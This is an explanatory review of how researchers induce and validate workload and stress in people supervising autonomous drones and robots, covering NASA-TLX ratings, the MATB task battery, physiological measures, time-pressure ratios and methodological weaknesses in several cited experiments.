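# Inducing and Validating Stress and Workload in Human Supervisors of Autonomous Systems

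## Supervising autonomous systems, and what workload and stress mean

A supervisor of autonomous systems monitors one or more machines that largely run themselves, sets their goals and intervenes when needed. On a drone search mission, for example, a supervisor might watch six drones fly their own routes across a map on her screen. When one reaches its target, she receives a message to find a building with a blue roof, so she opens the camera view, pans, zooms and finds it. Meanwhile, a danger zone has appeared across another drone's path, and she adds a waypoint to route the drone around it. A beep signals a request from a third drone for a yes or no answer on whether any of nine pictures shows a person. Then a fourth reports a failing engine, and she flies it by hand while the other five continue to fly themselves.

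Most of these details come from experiments. In *Metacognition, Hardiness, and Grit as Resilience Factors in Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Matthews, Panganiban and colleagues, 2019), students ran two or six simulated drones with the same kind of map, message window and camera. The beeping requests come from *Mental Workload Estimation Based on Physiological Features for Pilot-UAV Teaming Applications*, where the requests interrupt a pilot who is also flying an aircraft in a simulator.

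Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control, as opposed to manual control, in which a person steers the vehicle the whole time. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* divides it into two jobs, watching each drone's health and status and managing its mission and cameras. When that project began, the people flying the mission also had to remember to keep comparing health readings by hand with a manufacturer's checklist. More drones make both jobs harder. Participants in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* found three drones manageable but struggled with more than six, largely because the number of interactions between drones grows faster than the number of drones. Three drones form three pairs that someone has to keep apart, while six form fifteen. Software that grouped the drones into teams let participants stay "on the loop", directing whole teams,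 instead of "in the loop", steering every aircraft.

Researchers want to know when a supervisor starts to miss things, and whether tools meant to detect or relieve the strain work. Real emergencies are rare, dangerous and all different, and an investigator cannot repeat one with fewer drones to see what changes. Experimenters therefore produce the load themselves. Psychologists call this induction, the deliberate production of a mental state in an experiment. Its main advantage is that researchers can compare people's responses under different conditions. In the experiment by Matthews and colleagues, each of the 68 students sat through a five-minute resting baseline, then did a calm trial before each of two stressful ones, so the researchers could compare each student's responses under stress with that same student's responses at rest and in the calm trials.

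Researchers also have a practical reason to induce these states in a laboratory. Neubauer, Schaefer and colleagues (2020), in *Multimodal Physiological and Behavioral Measures to Estimate Human States and Decisions*, point out that software for estimating a person's state often needs many recordings, each labeled with that state, and that collecting enough of them in military operations can be impossible. In a laboratory, experimenters can label each recording by the condition in which it was made. These labels are accurate only if the condition induced the intended state, so careful experimenters add a manipulation check, a measurement that tests whether it did.

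### Demand, workload, stress and arousal

Task demand is what the situation requires of the person. The experimenter sets it, for example by assigning six drones instead of two, or by making targets expire after 45 seconds instead of 60. Mental workload, or workload for short, is the share of the person's limited mental capacity that the task demand takes up. Supervising six drones may take up all of a novice's capacity but leave an experienced supervisor with some to spare.

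Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, define workload differently, as the burden a person bears to reach a certain level of performance, which can include irritation and tiredness as well as occupied capacity. They also separate the load a designer intends to impose, the response of person and machine together, and the load the person experiences. These three do not always match. Someone who believes a task is too much may act as an overloaded person would, dropping parts of it and rushing the rest, even when the objective demand is low.

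Stress is the bodily and emotional response to demands that a person judges to threaten or exceed their ability to cope. Neubauer and colleagues follow the psychologist Richard Lazarus, for whom stress arises from how a person appraises a task and the means of coping they bring to it. A person facing a hard demand enters a challenge state if they think they can meet it and a threat state if they think they cannot. Both states activate the body, but under threat the blood vessels tighten and the heart pumps the same amount of blood or less, while under challenge resistance in the blood vessels falls and the heart pumps more. A stressor is a feature of the situation that an experimenter introduces to produce stress.

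Arousal is broader than stress. It means general bodily and mental activation, which can be pleasant or unpleasant. For example, a supervisor whose drone has just found a missing walker is highly aroused but not distressed.

Workload and stress can occur separately. A practised supervisor routing six drones around a storm may be too busy to hold a conversation but not stressed, because she has done it fifty times, expects to succeed and rather enjoys it. A supervisor whose only drone has lost radio contact above a village may be severely stressed, even though he has nothing to do but wait for the link to come back.

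It is hard to raise stress without also raising workload. Matthews and colleagues came close by leaving the two-drone task unchanged and adding scripted messages, most of them critical and all unrelated to the student's performance. Distress rose, but so did rated workload. Coping with criticism may itself take up mental capacity, or the students may have rated workload higher because they were annoyed, since the questionnaire covers frustration and a sense of success along with mental demand. Moving from two drones to six raised both distress and workload more than the criticism did, so demand and stress often rise together even when an experimenter wants to change only one.

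### Too little to do

Automation leaves supervisors with less to do, so they may spend far longer watching than acting. Norman Mackworth began the systematic study of how well people keep watch during the Second World War, when radar and sonar operators tended to miss rare signals near the end of a watch. He had volunteers watch a single hand move around a blank clock face in small equal steps for two hours and report the occasional larger jump. Detections fell by 10 to 15 per cent in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. Psychologists call the ability to hold attention over long periods vigilance, and its decline the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, false alarms usually fell along with detections, which suggests that watchers often become more reluctant to report signals rather than worse at seeing them.

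Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, notes that people can report an extremely high workload on a watch that appears undemanding, and attributes this to boredom. Neubauer and colleagues describe a rival account, in which constantly deciding whether a signal is present drains mental resources faster than the watcher can restore them. Two findings support this account: workload ratings rise when signals are harder to pick out, and the decline in performance during a watch is associated with feelings of mental exhaustion. Low task demand therefore does not imply low workload, and an experimenter who uses a long, quiet condition as a neutral baseline may be comparing one kind of strain with another.

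Overload and monotony also cause different kinds of fatigue. Active fatigue follows sustained high workload. Passive fatigue follows long stretches in which little happens, and it makes people less engaged and leads them to put in less effort. Several driving experiments that Neubauer and colleagues cite tested drivers with passive fatigue by having another vehicle appear suddenly from the side of the road moments after they took back manual control of an automated car. A supervisor whose drone fails after an uneventful hour is in much the same position. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels*, a study of a NASA computer task that makes people do several jobs at once, also lists frustration and inattention as effects of low workload.

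### The inverted U

If too much and too little are both harmful, performance might peak somewhere in between. A graph of performance against arousal would then look like an upside-down U, with performance poor when the person is half asleep, best at moderate arousal, and poor again in panic. The idea goes back to Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, who in 1908 trained mice to tell a light box from a dark one and gave them electric shocks for mistakes. When the two boxes differed clearly, the mice learned faster with stronger shocks. When the difference was slight, a medium shock worked best. Later psychologists treated shock strength as arousal and learning speed as performance in general, which is a large generalization from an experiment on mice.

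Researchers still use the curve as a working assumption. Neubauer and colleagues, for example, describe a main purpose of automation as keeping workload at a "moderate" level. The curve has only mixed support as a hypothesis about arousal, and it is hard to test fairly. A researcher who measures performance at only two levels of load can fit the curve to any result, by placing the person to the left of the peak if performance rises with load and to the right if it falls. A proper test needs at least three levels of load, a measure of arousal that does not depend on performance, and an advance prediction of where the peak lies.

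It is also unclear whether the horizontal axis represents a single quantity. Matthews and colleagues report from earlier work that heart, brain and blood-flow responses to demanding tasks do not rise and fall together. In their drone experiment, students engaged 77 per cent of their assigned targets in the calm trial just before the six-drone trial and 57 per cent with six drones, yet average heart rate showed no reliable change. The vigilance findings fit no better, because people on a dull watch do badly, as the left side of the curve predicts, but their bodies release more adrenaline rather than less.

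### Asking people

The commonest way to learn about workload is to ask for a rating. In the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, participants mark six lines, each divided into 20 equal steps, usually straight after the task. Each mark becomes a number from 0 to 100. In the full version they also go through all 15 possible pairs of the six scales and choose, for each pair, the one that contributed more to the workload of that task. Every scale appears in five pairs, so its weight, the number of times the participant chose it, runs from 0 to 5, and the six weights always add up to 15. The two scores are:

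Unweighted score = sum of the six ratings ÷ 6

Weighted score = sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15

The figures below are invented, for a supervisor who has just finished a fast mission.

| Scale | What the participant rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering, searching | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | Pushing, pulling, turning, controlling | 10 | 0 | 0 |
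| Temporal demand | Time pressure from the pace of the task | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance | Success in reaching the goals, from good (0) to poor (100) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | How hard the person had to work | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | Feeling insecure, irritated or stressed rather than content | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Sum | | 300 | 15 | 980 |

Her unweighted score is 300 ÷ 6 = 50, and her weighted score is 980 ÷ 15, or about 65. They differ mostly because her low rating for physical demand reduces the unweighted score but has zero weight in the weighted one. Many researchers skip the paired comparisons and use the unweighted score, which they call Raw TLX. Hart found 29 studies that compared the two scores, with mixed results on which was more sensitive. Some researchers add the six ratings instead of averaging them, so scores of 300 and 50 can describe the same person. The low end of the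 performance scale means success, which has confused some people, according to NASA's manual.

Workload ratings depend on memory and on comparison. A task feels easier after a much harder one, and participants tend to stretch or shrink the scale to fit the tasks in the experiment. According to Hart, there is also no agreed "redline", a score above which workload is too high. Showing participants a replay can help with the memory problem. The NASA manual cites a helicopter simulation and a supervisory control simulation in which people rated their workload again while watching a replay, and these ratings agreed closely with their original ones.

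Rating six scales takes too long in the middle of a mission, so there are quicker methods. Instantaneous Self Assessment comes from air traffic control. At fixed intervals during the task, the person presses one of five buttons that range from under-used to overloaded. The Bedford scale comes from test flying and has ten points. The rater chooses one by answering a few yes-or-no questions about whether the task was possible, whether the workload was tolerable and how much spare capacity was left. A single rating takes little time, but it doesn't show what caused the workload, and giving it is one more thing for the person to do.

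Self-reports of workload may also be coarse. In *Granular estimation of user cognitive workload using multi-modal physiological sensors*, Wang, Stevens and colleagues (2024) had people drive a simulated snow vehicle by remote control and stop at milestones to solve arithmetic problems of five grades of difficulty. After each stop, participants rated their overall workload once on a 21-point scale, but the ratings did not distinguish between the easier grades.

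Two other questionnaires measure feelings rather than load. The Dundee Stress State Questionnaire, or DSSQ, separates task engagement ("I was determined to succeed"), distress ("I felt tense") and worry ("I reflected about myself"). Its short form has 21 items, and researchers usually give it before and after a task to measure the change. In the drone experiment, engagement rose slightly with six drones and fell under criticism, a difference that a single stress score would have hidden. The Self-Assessment Manikin uses rows of cartoon figures instead of words. People pick the figures that match how pleasant, aroused and in control they feel, which takes seconds and needs little translation. Both methods are limited, like all self-report, because people misjudge their own states, forget them, or prefer not to admit to them.

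### Watching performance

Performance measures record how well a person does a task, using data such as reaction times, targets found, errors, and missed faults. Researchers often add a small secondary task, such as pressing a key when a light comes on, and treat slower responses to it as a sign that the main task has used up the person's spare capacity. More specific measures for supervisors include how often they intervene, how long each intervention takes, and "fan-out", the number of similar robots one person can handle.

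Performance is an imperfect measure of workload because a supervisor can keep her results steady by trying harder as her workload rises. Different levels of demand may therefore produce the same score, and by the time the score drops, the harm has happened. Skill, motivation, strategy and the task itself also affect scores. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the number of problems answered was the only measure that differed across all five levels of arithmetic difficulty, falling from an average of 7.6 in half a minute to 1.2. Part of that fall was due to the arithmetic itself, since longer sums take more time even when the person is relaxed.

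### Signals from the heart and skin

Sensors on the chest record the electrical spike of each heartbeat. Researchers use these spikes to calculate heart rate and heart rate variability, the variation in time between successive beats. Heart rate typically rises under load, and variability falls. Posture, movement, breathing, age and fitness also affect both measures. Fatigue tends to slow the heart and raise variability, so a supervisor who is both overloaded and tired may show little change in either measure.

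The drone experiment shows why heart rate variability needs careful interpretation. Variability unexpectedly rose in both stressful conditions, and Matthews and colleagues suggest that the students were working to control their emotions. But some of the rise may have come from the length of the trials, which lasted ten minutes in the stressful conditions and five in the calm ones. The experimenters measured the spread of all the heartbeats in each trial, and longer recordings tend to give larger values, which is why researchers generally fix the length of the window.

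Electrodermal activity is the change in the skin's electrical conductance caused by sweating. It has a background level that drifts over minutes and quick responses that begin one to four seconds after an event. The sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, controls the sweat glands, so the signal is a fairly direct sign of arousal. It does not show whether the arousal is pleasant, and Neubauer and colleagues say it is nearly impossible to label a single response as attention, anxiety or anger without knowing what provoked it. Anything new or surprising triggers a response, as does a deep breath or a movement. People also differ considerably in how reactive their skin is, so researchers compare each person's readings with others from the same person.

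### Signals from the brain and eyes

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Analysts split the signal into frequency bands. Power in the theta band, at roughly 4 to 8 cycles a second, tends to rise when a task loads working memory, while power in the alpha band just above it tends to fall. But theta also rises as people grow drowsy, so the same reading can come from an overloaded supervisor or one who is nodding off. Blinks, head movements, sweat and nearby electronics all contaminate the recording. Muscle activity in the face, such as jaw clenching, especially affects the fastest band, gamma, and can be mistaken for brain activity. This matters for the drone experiment, where gamma was one of the bands that rose under both stressors.

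Some laboratories also measure blood oxygen in the brain with near-infrared light through the forehead, or the speed of blood flow with ultrasound. In the drone experiment, blood flow was slowest in the criticism condition, in which students also became less engaged. Matthews and colleagues note that such a decline usually indicates a loss of sustained attention.

Eye trackers record where a person looks, how long each gaze lasts, how often they blink and how wide their pupils are. Long gazes may mean that the person finds the information hard to take in. The proportion of time the eyelids are more than 80 per cent closed is a standard measure of drowsiness. Pupils widen with mental effort, but only by about 0.1 to 1 millimetre, while their diameter ranges from 2 to 8 millimetres. Light also changes pupil size, so a supervisor's pupils change when she glances from a dark map to a bright camera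 view, even if she isn't thinking any harder. As of a 2020 review by Neubauer and colleagues, no widely accepted model could predict the effect of light in such complex scenes.

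## Raising workload by adding simultaneous tasks

The most direct way to raise a supervisor's workload is to give her more to do at once. Matthews and colleagues did this by assigning six drones instead of two. Many laboratories use the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), which requires neither drones nor pilot training. NASA's Langley Research Center developed it in the early 1990s as a simplified version of the tasks that aircrew do simultaneously in flight. Its versions include MATB-II (2011) and OpenMATB (2020), which is free and which experimenters can adjust by editing a script file. Later programs such as AeroStim are also derived from MATB.

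### The four tasks in MATB

Each task has its own window on the screen. In system monitoring, the person watches two lights and four gauges. Normally a green light is on, a red light is off, and the pointers hover near the middle of the gauges. The person presses the matching key when the green light goes out, the red light comes on, or a pointer strays too far. The program records how quickly they respond, which faults they miss, and how often they press a key when nothing is wrong.

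In the tracking task, a target drifts and the person uses a joystick to keep it in the middle of the window. The usual score is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the centre, in pixels. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so readings of 10, 10, 10 and 50 pixels have a root mean square error of about 26, compared with a plain average of 20. Tracking can also run on autopilot, so that the person doesn't have to steer.

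In the communications task, a recorded voice reads out a call sign, one of four radios and a frequency such as 127.550. The person should select that radio on the screen and set the frequency if the call sign is their own, and ignore calls to other aircraft. In resource management, the person keeps two main fuel tanks near 2,500 units each by switching eight pumps on and off. When a pump fails, it turns red and the person has to find another route for fuel from the supply tanks. The score is how far the fuel levels in the two main tanks drift from the target.

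Doing these tasks together is much harder than doing any one of them. While someone sets a radio frequency, the target drifts, a tank drains, and a gauge may stray unnoticed. An experimenter can raise the load by switching on more of the tasks, scheduling more events per minute, starting a new event before the person has dealt with the last one, or turning off the autopilot for tracking. Scheduling more events per minute raises the load partly through time pressure, because it leaves less time for each event. Experimenters can also make individual tasks harder, for instance by shrinking the tracking target or making the fuel leak faster.

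### Which tasks compete with each other

Some added tasks may raise workload much more than others. One explanation is multiple resource theory, developed by the psychologist Christopher Wickens, which holds that people have several limited mental resources rather than one general supply, and that tasks interfere most when they draw on the same one. Seeing and hearing draw on different resources, so two visual tasks should interfere more than a visual task and an auditory one. Processing language and processing spatial information also draw on different resources. Reading a text message while listening to a radio call is difficult because both involve language, even though one uses the eyes and the other the ears.

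For MATB, the theory predicts that a person who is already tracking will perform worse with extra gauges than with extra radio calls. But the standard radio task is only partly auditory, because after hearing the message, the person has to look at the radio window and set the frequency by hand. A version in which people answer aloud should conflict less with tracking.

Han, Norton and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of Multiple Resource Theory Design Principles on Robot Teleoperation*, tested multiple resource theory with a real robot. Eleven people, eight of them first responders, drove the robot through a course of about 92 square metres, looking for four hidden threats. To clear a threat, they had to read the direction of a C-shaped symbol through the robot's camera. Every 30 seconds they also received a new sequence of five directions, such as "up, left, left, down, right", which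 they had to remember and enter on a game controller.

Each person did four runs. The directions appeared as words on the screen or came through headphones. A cue to the nearest threat was either a line on the display or a ping in the headphones that seemed to come from the threat's direction. Han and colleagues predicted that runs would be easier with the directions and the cue split between screen and headphones than with both in the same place. They found no reliable difference in workload ratings, collisions, or the time taken to clear the course, which averaged about eight minutes in every condition. The share of correct entries in the memory task varied across the four conditions (p = 0.044), but no two conditions differed reliably after correction for multiple comparisons.

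This is only weak evidence against the theory. Eleven people are too few to reveal a modest difference, and most found all four threats, which left little room for improvement. The theory also does not clearly predict that hearing both the cue and the directions should be harder than hearing one and seeing the other. The two sounds competed with each other, but they left the eyes free for driving, which relied on the camera picture in all four conditions. Whether people read or heard the directions, they also had to remember words and press buttons. Still, an experimenter cannot assume that moving a task from the screen to headphones will lower workload.

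### Setting workload levels with a computer model

*Predicting task performance for intelligent human-machine interactions* (Heard, Baskaran and Adams, 2022) used MATB-II to represent a person supervising a remotely piloted aircraft. Participants came on two days. On the first, they had ten minutes of training and then three 15-minute trials, one each at underload, normal load and overload. The order varied between participants, and five-minute breaks gave heart rate and other signals time to settle.

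| Task | Underload | Normal load | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Autopilot throughout | Switches between autopilot and manual about every 2.5 minutes | Manual throughout |
| System monitoring | 1 fault a minute | 5 faults a minute | 20 faults a minute |
| Resource management | No failed pumps | Alternates each minute between no failed pumps and one or two | Two or more failed pumps |
| Communications | Up to 2 requests | 2 to 8 requests | 8 or more requests |

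On the second day, participants did one 35-minute trial of seven five-minute conditions, which imitated work in which the load changes without a pause. The conditions had three possible orders, each containing all six possible changes between levels exactly once. One order was underload, normal load, overload, underload, overload, normal load, underload. Heard and colleagues chose five minutes because a change in workload takes about that long to show in physiological signals.

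*Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (Fortune, Adams and Heard, 2025) describes the same experiment but gives the number of radio requests per condition, while Heard and colleagues seem to give it per minute. A 15-minute overload trial would have about ten requests by the first account and at least 120 by the second, so another laboratory would need to know which is right to reproduce the condition.

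The researchers planned the workload levels with IMPRINT Pro, a program that predicts the workload of a job before anyone does it. In this experiment, it divided workload into cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical channels. The modeller specifies which tasks are active at each moment and how much they demand of each channel, and the program combines these demands into a predicted workload. Heard and colleagues then used the predictions as "ground-truth" labels to train software that estimates workload from heart rate and other bodily signals.

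But the model leaves out how much capacity each person has, so it assigns the same workload to a novice and to someone who has spent years with flight simulators and finds tracking easy. Software trained on these labels learns to recognise which condition the experimenter scheduled. If the experienced participant is comfortable in a condition labelled as overload, the researchers will count the software as correct when it reports overload and wrong when it detects that he is comfortable.

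The timing of the labels can also be wrong. On the second day, the predicted workload drops as soon as the condition changes from overload to underload, but people may not recover at once. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* describes an earlier experiment in which people performed worse just after moving from a hard period to an easy one than they did in trials that were easy throughout.

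Fortune and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that earlier software estimated speech workload from a model fixed beforehand and so missed differences between people. Their replacement analyses the participant's voice, including its loudness, pitch and speed. However, they trained it on labels from IMPRINT Pro, so the model still determines which estimates count as correct. Heard and colleagues also collected workload ratings from the participants. Comparing each person's ratings with the predictions is a better test of whether the settings produced the intended workload levels.

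### How well MATB separates levels of workload

*MATB for assessing different mental workload levels*, a 2024 review, covers 19 experiments that each had at least a low and a high level of load. Average NASA-TLX scores rose from about 25 at low load to 63 at high load, and average tracking error rose from about 32 to 56 pixels. High-load conditions with more events per minute tended to get higher ratings. Event rate accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in ratings among the high-load conditions, but only about a quarter among the low-load conditions.

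"Low" and "high" mean different things in different laboratories. Low-load conditions ranged from 0.6 to 17.2 events per minute and high-load conditions from 9 to 65, so one team's low load had nearly twice as many events per minute as another team's high load. The ratings also overlapped, with average scores as high as 56 for low-load conditions and as low as 45 for high-load conditions. Only seven of the 19 publications described their settings in enough detail for others to repeat the experiment.

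Several experiments found worse tracking and slower reactions at high load, but one found no change in tracking, reaction time or accuracy. Another experiment, which also varied the carbon dioxide in the air, tested loads of 0.6, 3 and 9 events a minute. People performed best at 3, and their performance did not differ reliably between 0.6 and 9. If the researchers had tested only 0.6 and 9, they might have concluded that load had no effect on performance.

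That experiment's high level was the lowest high level in the MATB review, so it may not have overloaded anyone. At the low level, each task produced an event only once every five minutes, or two or three times in a 12-minute condition. A single miss therefore changed the score considerably, which may also partly explain the poor scores at that level. The review recommends using more than two levels, keeping manual tracking identical at all of them, and always collecting NASA-TLX ratings.

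In *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking*, Sale, Stolar and colleagues (2026) gave 72 students all four OpenMATB tasks at three levels of load. At higher levels, faults and radio calls came more often, fuel leaked faster, and the tracking target shrank. At every level, half of the radio calls were for the participant, who answered by repeating the frequency aloud. The students practised until they reached 80 per cent accuracy, then did a two-minute block at each level, followed by an eight-minute block at each. The experimenters did not tell them which level they were doing, and assigned 12 students to each of the six possible orders.

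NASA-TLX ratings rose with load, as intended, but performance fell in only some tasks. In the longer blocks, tracking and fuel management got worse. Students caught a somewhat larger share of faults at moderate load than at low load, and their accuracy on radio calls rose by 1.14 standard deviations from low to moderate load and by another 0.72 from moderate to high. They responded more slowly to both faults and calls. Frequent events may have kept the students ready for the next one by leaving less time for their attention to wander.

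Part of the decline in tracking came from the scoring method. Sale and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of time the cursor spent inside the target. The target was smaller at high load, so a student who steered equally well in both conditions would have scored lower.

Sale and colleagues also filmed the students with an ordinary webcam. At high load, the students moved their heads and eyes faster, narrowed their eyes, and opened their mouths wider. Sale and colleagues link much of this to the tasks themselves, since students had to speak to answer radio calls and probably looked down more often at the keyboard. Software trained on such movements may therefore detect what people are doing rather than how much of their capacity the work takes up.

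The software identified the load level of one-minute stretches correctly 85 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for software that used task performance. But neighbouring stretches overlapped by half, and the researchers split them at random between training and testing, so the test data often contained moments from the training data. Accuracy fell to 43 per cent on people who were not in the training data, where guessing would give 33 per cent. Software trained only on a student's own two-minute blocks was 37 per cent accurate on the same student's eight-minute blocks, little better than chance.

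### More camera views and more failures

An experimenter can also add more of the same task, which is closer to giving a supervisor another robot. In *MOCAS* (Jo, Wang and colleagues, 2022), participants watched live video from one, two or four patrol robots moving at one of three speeds, and clicked on any view that showed an abnormal object. They gained one point for a correct click and lost three for each abnormal object they missed. The nine combinations of robot count and speed were presented in random order and lasted about two minutes each. The published data cover 21 people.

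More views and faster robots both raised NASA-TLX ratings. The number of views had a larger effect than speed, with a partial eta squared (a measure of effect size from 0 to 1) of 0.72 versus 0.53. Adding views did not appear to matter more when the robots were fast. Jo and colleagues used one set of NASA-TLX weights for everyone instead of letting participants choose their own, but the unweighted scores showed the same pattern. All the extra work was visual, the kind that multiple resource theory predicts will interfere most, but the experiment had no auditory task for comparison. Ratings of arousal and pleasantness also differed between conditions, so the manipulation changed more than workload.

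Jo and colleagues labeled their recordings by each participant's NASA-TLX score rather than by condition. They called scores up to 40 low, scores from 40 to 60 medium, and scores above 60 high. They therefore did not have to assume that four views overload everyone, but the labels were only as accurate as the participants' ratings.

In *Design of an Adaptive Human-Machine System Based on Dynamical Pattern Recognition*, Zhang, Yin and Wang (2017) raised workload by making automation fail. Seven male graduate students monitored the air in a simulated spacecraft cabin. Automatic systems normally kept the oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure and temperature within narrow limits, and when one failed, the student had to control it by hand. Over six 15-minute conditions, the number of failed systems was one, three, four, four, three and one. Zhang and colleagues assumed that all the systems were equally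 hard to control. But correcting one system can disturb another, so a fourth failure may add more work than the first.

The students' ratings of effort, fatigue and anxiety all varied across the conditions. Because the load rose and then fell, the researchers could compare conditions with the same number of failures before and after the peak. However, this fixed order always put the heaviest load in the middle, and it mixed the effects of falling demand in the second half with those of any fatigue that had built up.

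Zhang and colleagues labelled workload by performance, assigning a higher workload the worse a student controlled the cabin. A student who coped by working extremely hard therefore received a low label, and a bored student who neglected the display could receive a high one. They argue that their index can distinguish low alertness from high demand because it also counts small deviations from the target. But a single score cannot show whether low alertness or high demand caused a particular drop in performance.

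This rule also made their software look more accurate. When it used brain and heart signals without the student's measured performance, it picked the correct workload level out of five about 53 per cent of the time. Adding recent performance raised this to 80 per cent. Since the labels came from performance, some of the gain probably came from predicting a student's score from his score a few seconds earlier.

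### Dropped tasks, practice and ceilings

People with too much to do may drop a task, which researchers call task shedding. Their workload may then be lower than in a supposedly easier condition. In the robot experiment, one participant did not respond to the memory task at all when both the directions and the threat cue were on the screen. Han and colleagues suggest that this participant may have been overloaded, but the experiment's instructions ranked the memory task last of four priorities, so ignoring it was also reasonable. The MATB review recommends asking people to do all four tasks without ranking them, but participants may still set their own priorities.

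An overall score can hide task shedding. Heard and colleagues convert performance on each task to a value between 0 and 1 and average the values for the active tasks. A participant who scores 0.75 on all four tasks therefore gets the same overall score as one who abandons one task, scoring 0, and does the other three perfectly. Researchers can tell them apart only by examining each task separately. They can also use the separate scores to identify participants who press keys constantly in the hope of catching faults by luck, since these participants miss few faults but raise many false alarms.

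Practice changes the workload that a given setting produces. Thirteen of the 19 MATB experiments in the review included training, and the review recommends at least three five-minute sessions with increasing load. Zhang and colleagues trained people for more than ten hours, kept only those who performed consistently well, and reported negligible learning between their two sessions. However, their results describe highly practised people, and a novice might find even one failed system demanding.

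With less training, the order of conditions matters more. Improvement during the session partly cancels the effect of the added demand if everyone goes from low load to high, and exaggerates it if everyone goes from high to low. Varying the order between participants balances practice across the group, but each person's own data still mix practice with load, which is a problem for researchers who train software on one person at a time. One study in the review set the high event rate separately for each participant, based on performance during training. This brings the load closer to the same share of each person's capacity, but participants then do different tasks.

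Performance scores can also reach a ceiling. If nearly everyone finds all the threats, as in the robot experiment, an added task may raise workload considerably before the number of threats found changes. Workload also has a ceiling. Once a task takes up all of a person's capacity, adding events only increases the number left undone. Raising the rate from 40 to 60 events a minute might then lower the score without changing the person's state. If workload ratings level off while scores keep falling across several levels of load, workload has probably reached its ceiling.

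## Creating time pressure

Rerouting a drone around a storm is easy with two minutes to spare and hard with ten seconds. Experimenters can therefore raise a supervisor's workload without adding any tasks, by leaving her less time for the ones she has. They often express time pressure as a ratio:

Time pressure = time required ÷ time available

The time required is how long the person needs to do the work, and the time available is how long the situation allows for it. If the ratio of time required to time available is 0.5, the work fills half of the available time. If the ratio is above 1, the person cannot finish everything without speeding up or leaving something out.

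### Where the ratio comes from

Engineers at the Douglas Aircraft Company began using the ratio in 1975 to work out whether a planned cockpit crew could do everything a flight required. Stone, Gulick and Gabriel explain the method in *Use of Task Timeline Analysis to Assess Crew Workload*. The engineers divided a flight into segments, such as the climb from 1,000 to 3,000 feet, which lasted just over a minute. The aircraft's performance determined the time available in each segment. To find the time required, the engineers listed every small action and added up the durations, which came from flight videos, stopwatch timings of speech and a formula for how long it takes to reach a control. Setting a new altitude took nine steps, including the captain's spoken request, the first officer's turn of a knob and his report that the altitude was set.

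Hendy, Liao and Milgram (1997), in *Combining time and intensity effects in assessing operator information-processing load*, modeled workload as the time a person needs to process information divided by the time allowed for the decision. Some researchers had attributed workload to time and others to the amount of information, and Hendy and colleagues examined both factors in a simulation of air traffic control. In their model, the ratio determines both workload ratings and performance, and more information raises workload because it takes longer to process. If they are right, adding a drone and shortening a deadline both raise workload by increasing this ratio.

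The ratio has some support as a practical measure. *Operator work load* tested three measures on users of a large interactive computer system. The ratio for each subtask and the users' own ratings of time stress were both significant and easy to use.

However, a radio call and a gauge check that take equally long add the same amount to a single ratio, while multiple resource theory predicts that the gauge check will interfere more with steering. The Douglas program also probably overstated the load, because it added up the durations of a crew member's actions as if they came one after another, although people can listen while setting a switch. The engineers partly addressed this by calculating separate ratios for the eyes, each hand, the feet, and speech and hearing together.

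The time required also depends on the person. Szalma and Teo (2012) define task demands as only what a researcher can specify without reference to anyone's response. By that definition, a 20-second deadline is a task demand, but the time required is not. Suppose a novice needs 20 seconds to reroute a drone and an expert needs 10. With a 20-second deadline, the ratio of time required to time available is 1.0 for the novice and 0.5 for the expert. Readers therefore cannot calculate the ratio if an experimenter reports only the deadline.

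### Why a moderate average can still overload

Suppose a supervisor has three drones, and each needs 12 seconds of her attention every minute. The ratio of time required to time available is 36 ÷ 60 = 0.6. The experimenter can raise it to 1.0 by adding two drones, which increases the time required to 60 seconds, or by having each of the three drones need its 12 seconds of attention every 36 seconds, which cuts the time available to 36 seconds.

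Whether a ratio of 0.6 is comfortable depends on when the requests come. Suppose all three drones send requests for help at the same moment, and each request expires after 30 seconds. The supervisor finishes the first at 12 seconds, the second at 24 and the third at 36, six seconds too late. The ratio over those 30 seconds is 36 ÷ 30 = 1.2, although over the whole minute it is still 0.6.

The choice of period therefore matters. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019), a survey of mathematical models, describes a related measure called the utilization ratio, the share of a chosen period that a person spends busy. Averaged over a minute, it is 60 per cent whether the three requests come together or 20 seconds apart. A version with a "forgetting factor" gives recent activity more weight, so it responds faster to a burst of requests. But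 nobody can be busy more than 100 per cent of the time, so utilization cannot show how far behind a supervisor has fallen. Researchers can measure this by recording how long each request waits and how many expire.

Similar arithmetic can predict how many drones one person can handle. Crandall (2009) defines neglect time as how long a vehicle keeps performing acceptably without attention, and interaction time as how long the operator needs to restore that performance. A drone in the example has a neglect time of 48 seconds and an interaction time of 12 seconds, so one person could in theory handle (48 + 12) ÷ 12 = 5 drones. Crandall warns that the two measures are not enough on their own. The calculation works only if requests arrive in perfect sequence and the supervisor switches between drones instantly.

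Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added waiting time to such predictions. A drone may wait because the operator is dealing with others, or because the operator has lost track of the situation and is slow to respond. This reduced the predicted number of drones by up to 67 per cent, enough to lower a prediction of 12 drones to four. Lost awareness caused most of the delay. Even when automation left the operator only the exceptions to handle, this kind of waiting cut the predicted number by 36 per cent.

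Adding this delay to the example makes the burst much worse. If the supervisor needs four seconds to work out what is happening each time she turns to a new drone, each request takes 16 seconds instead of 12, and the ratio over the minute rises from 0.6 to 0.8. In the burst, she finishes the three requests at 16, 32 and 48 seconds, so two of them expire.

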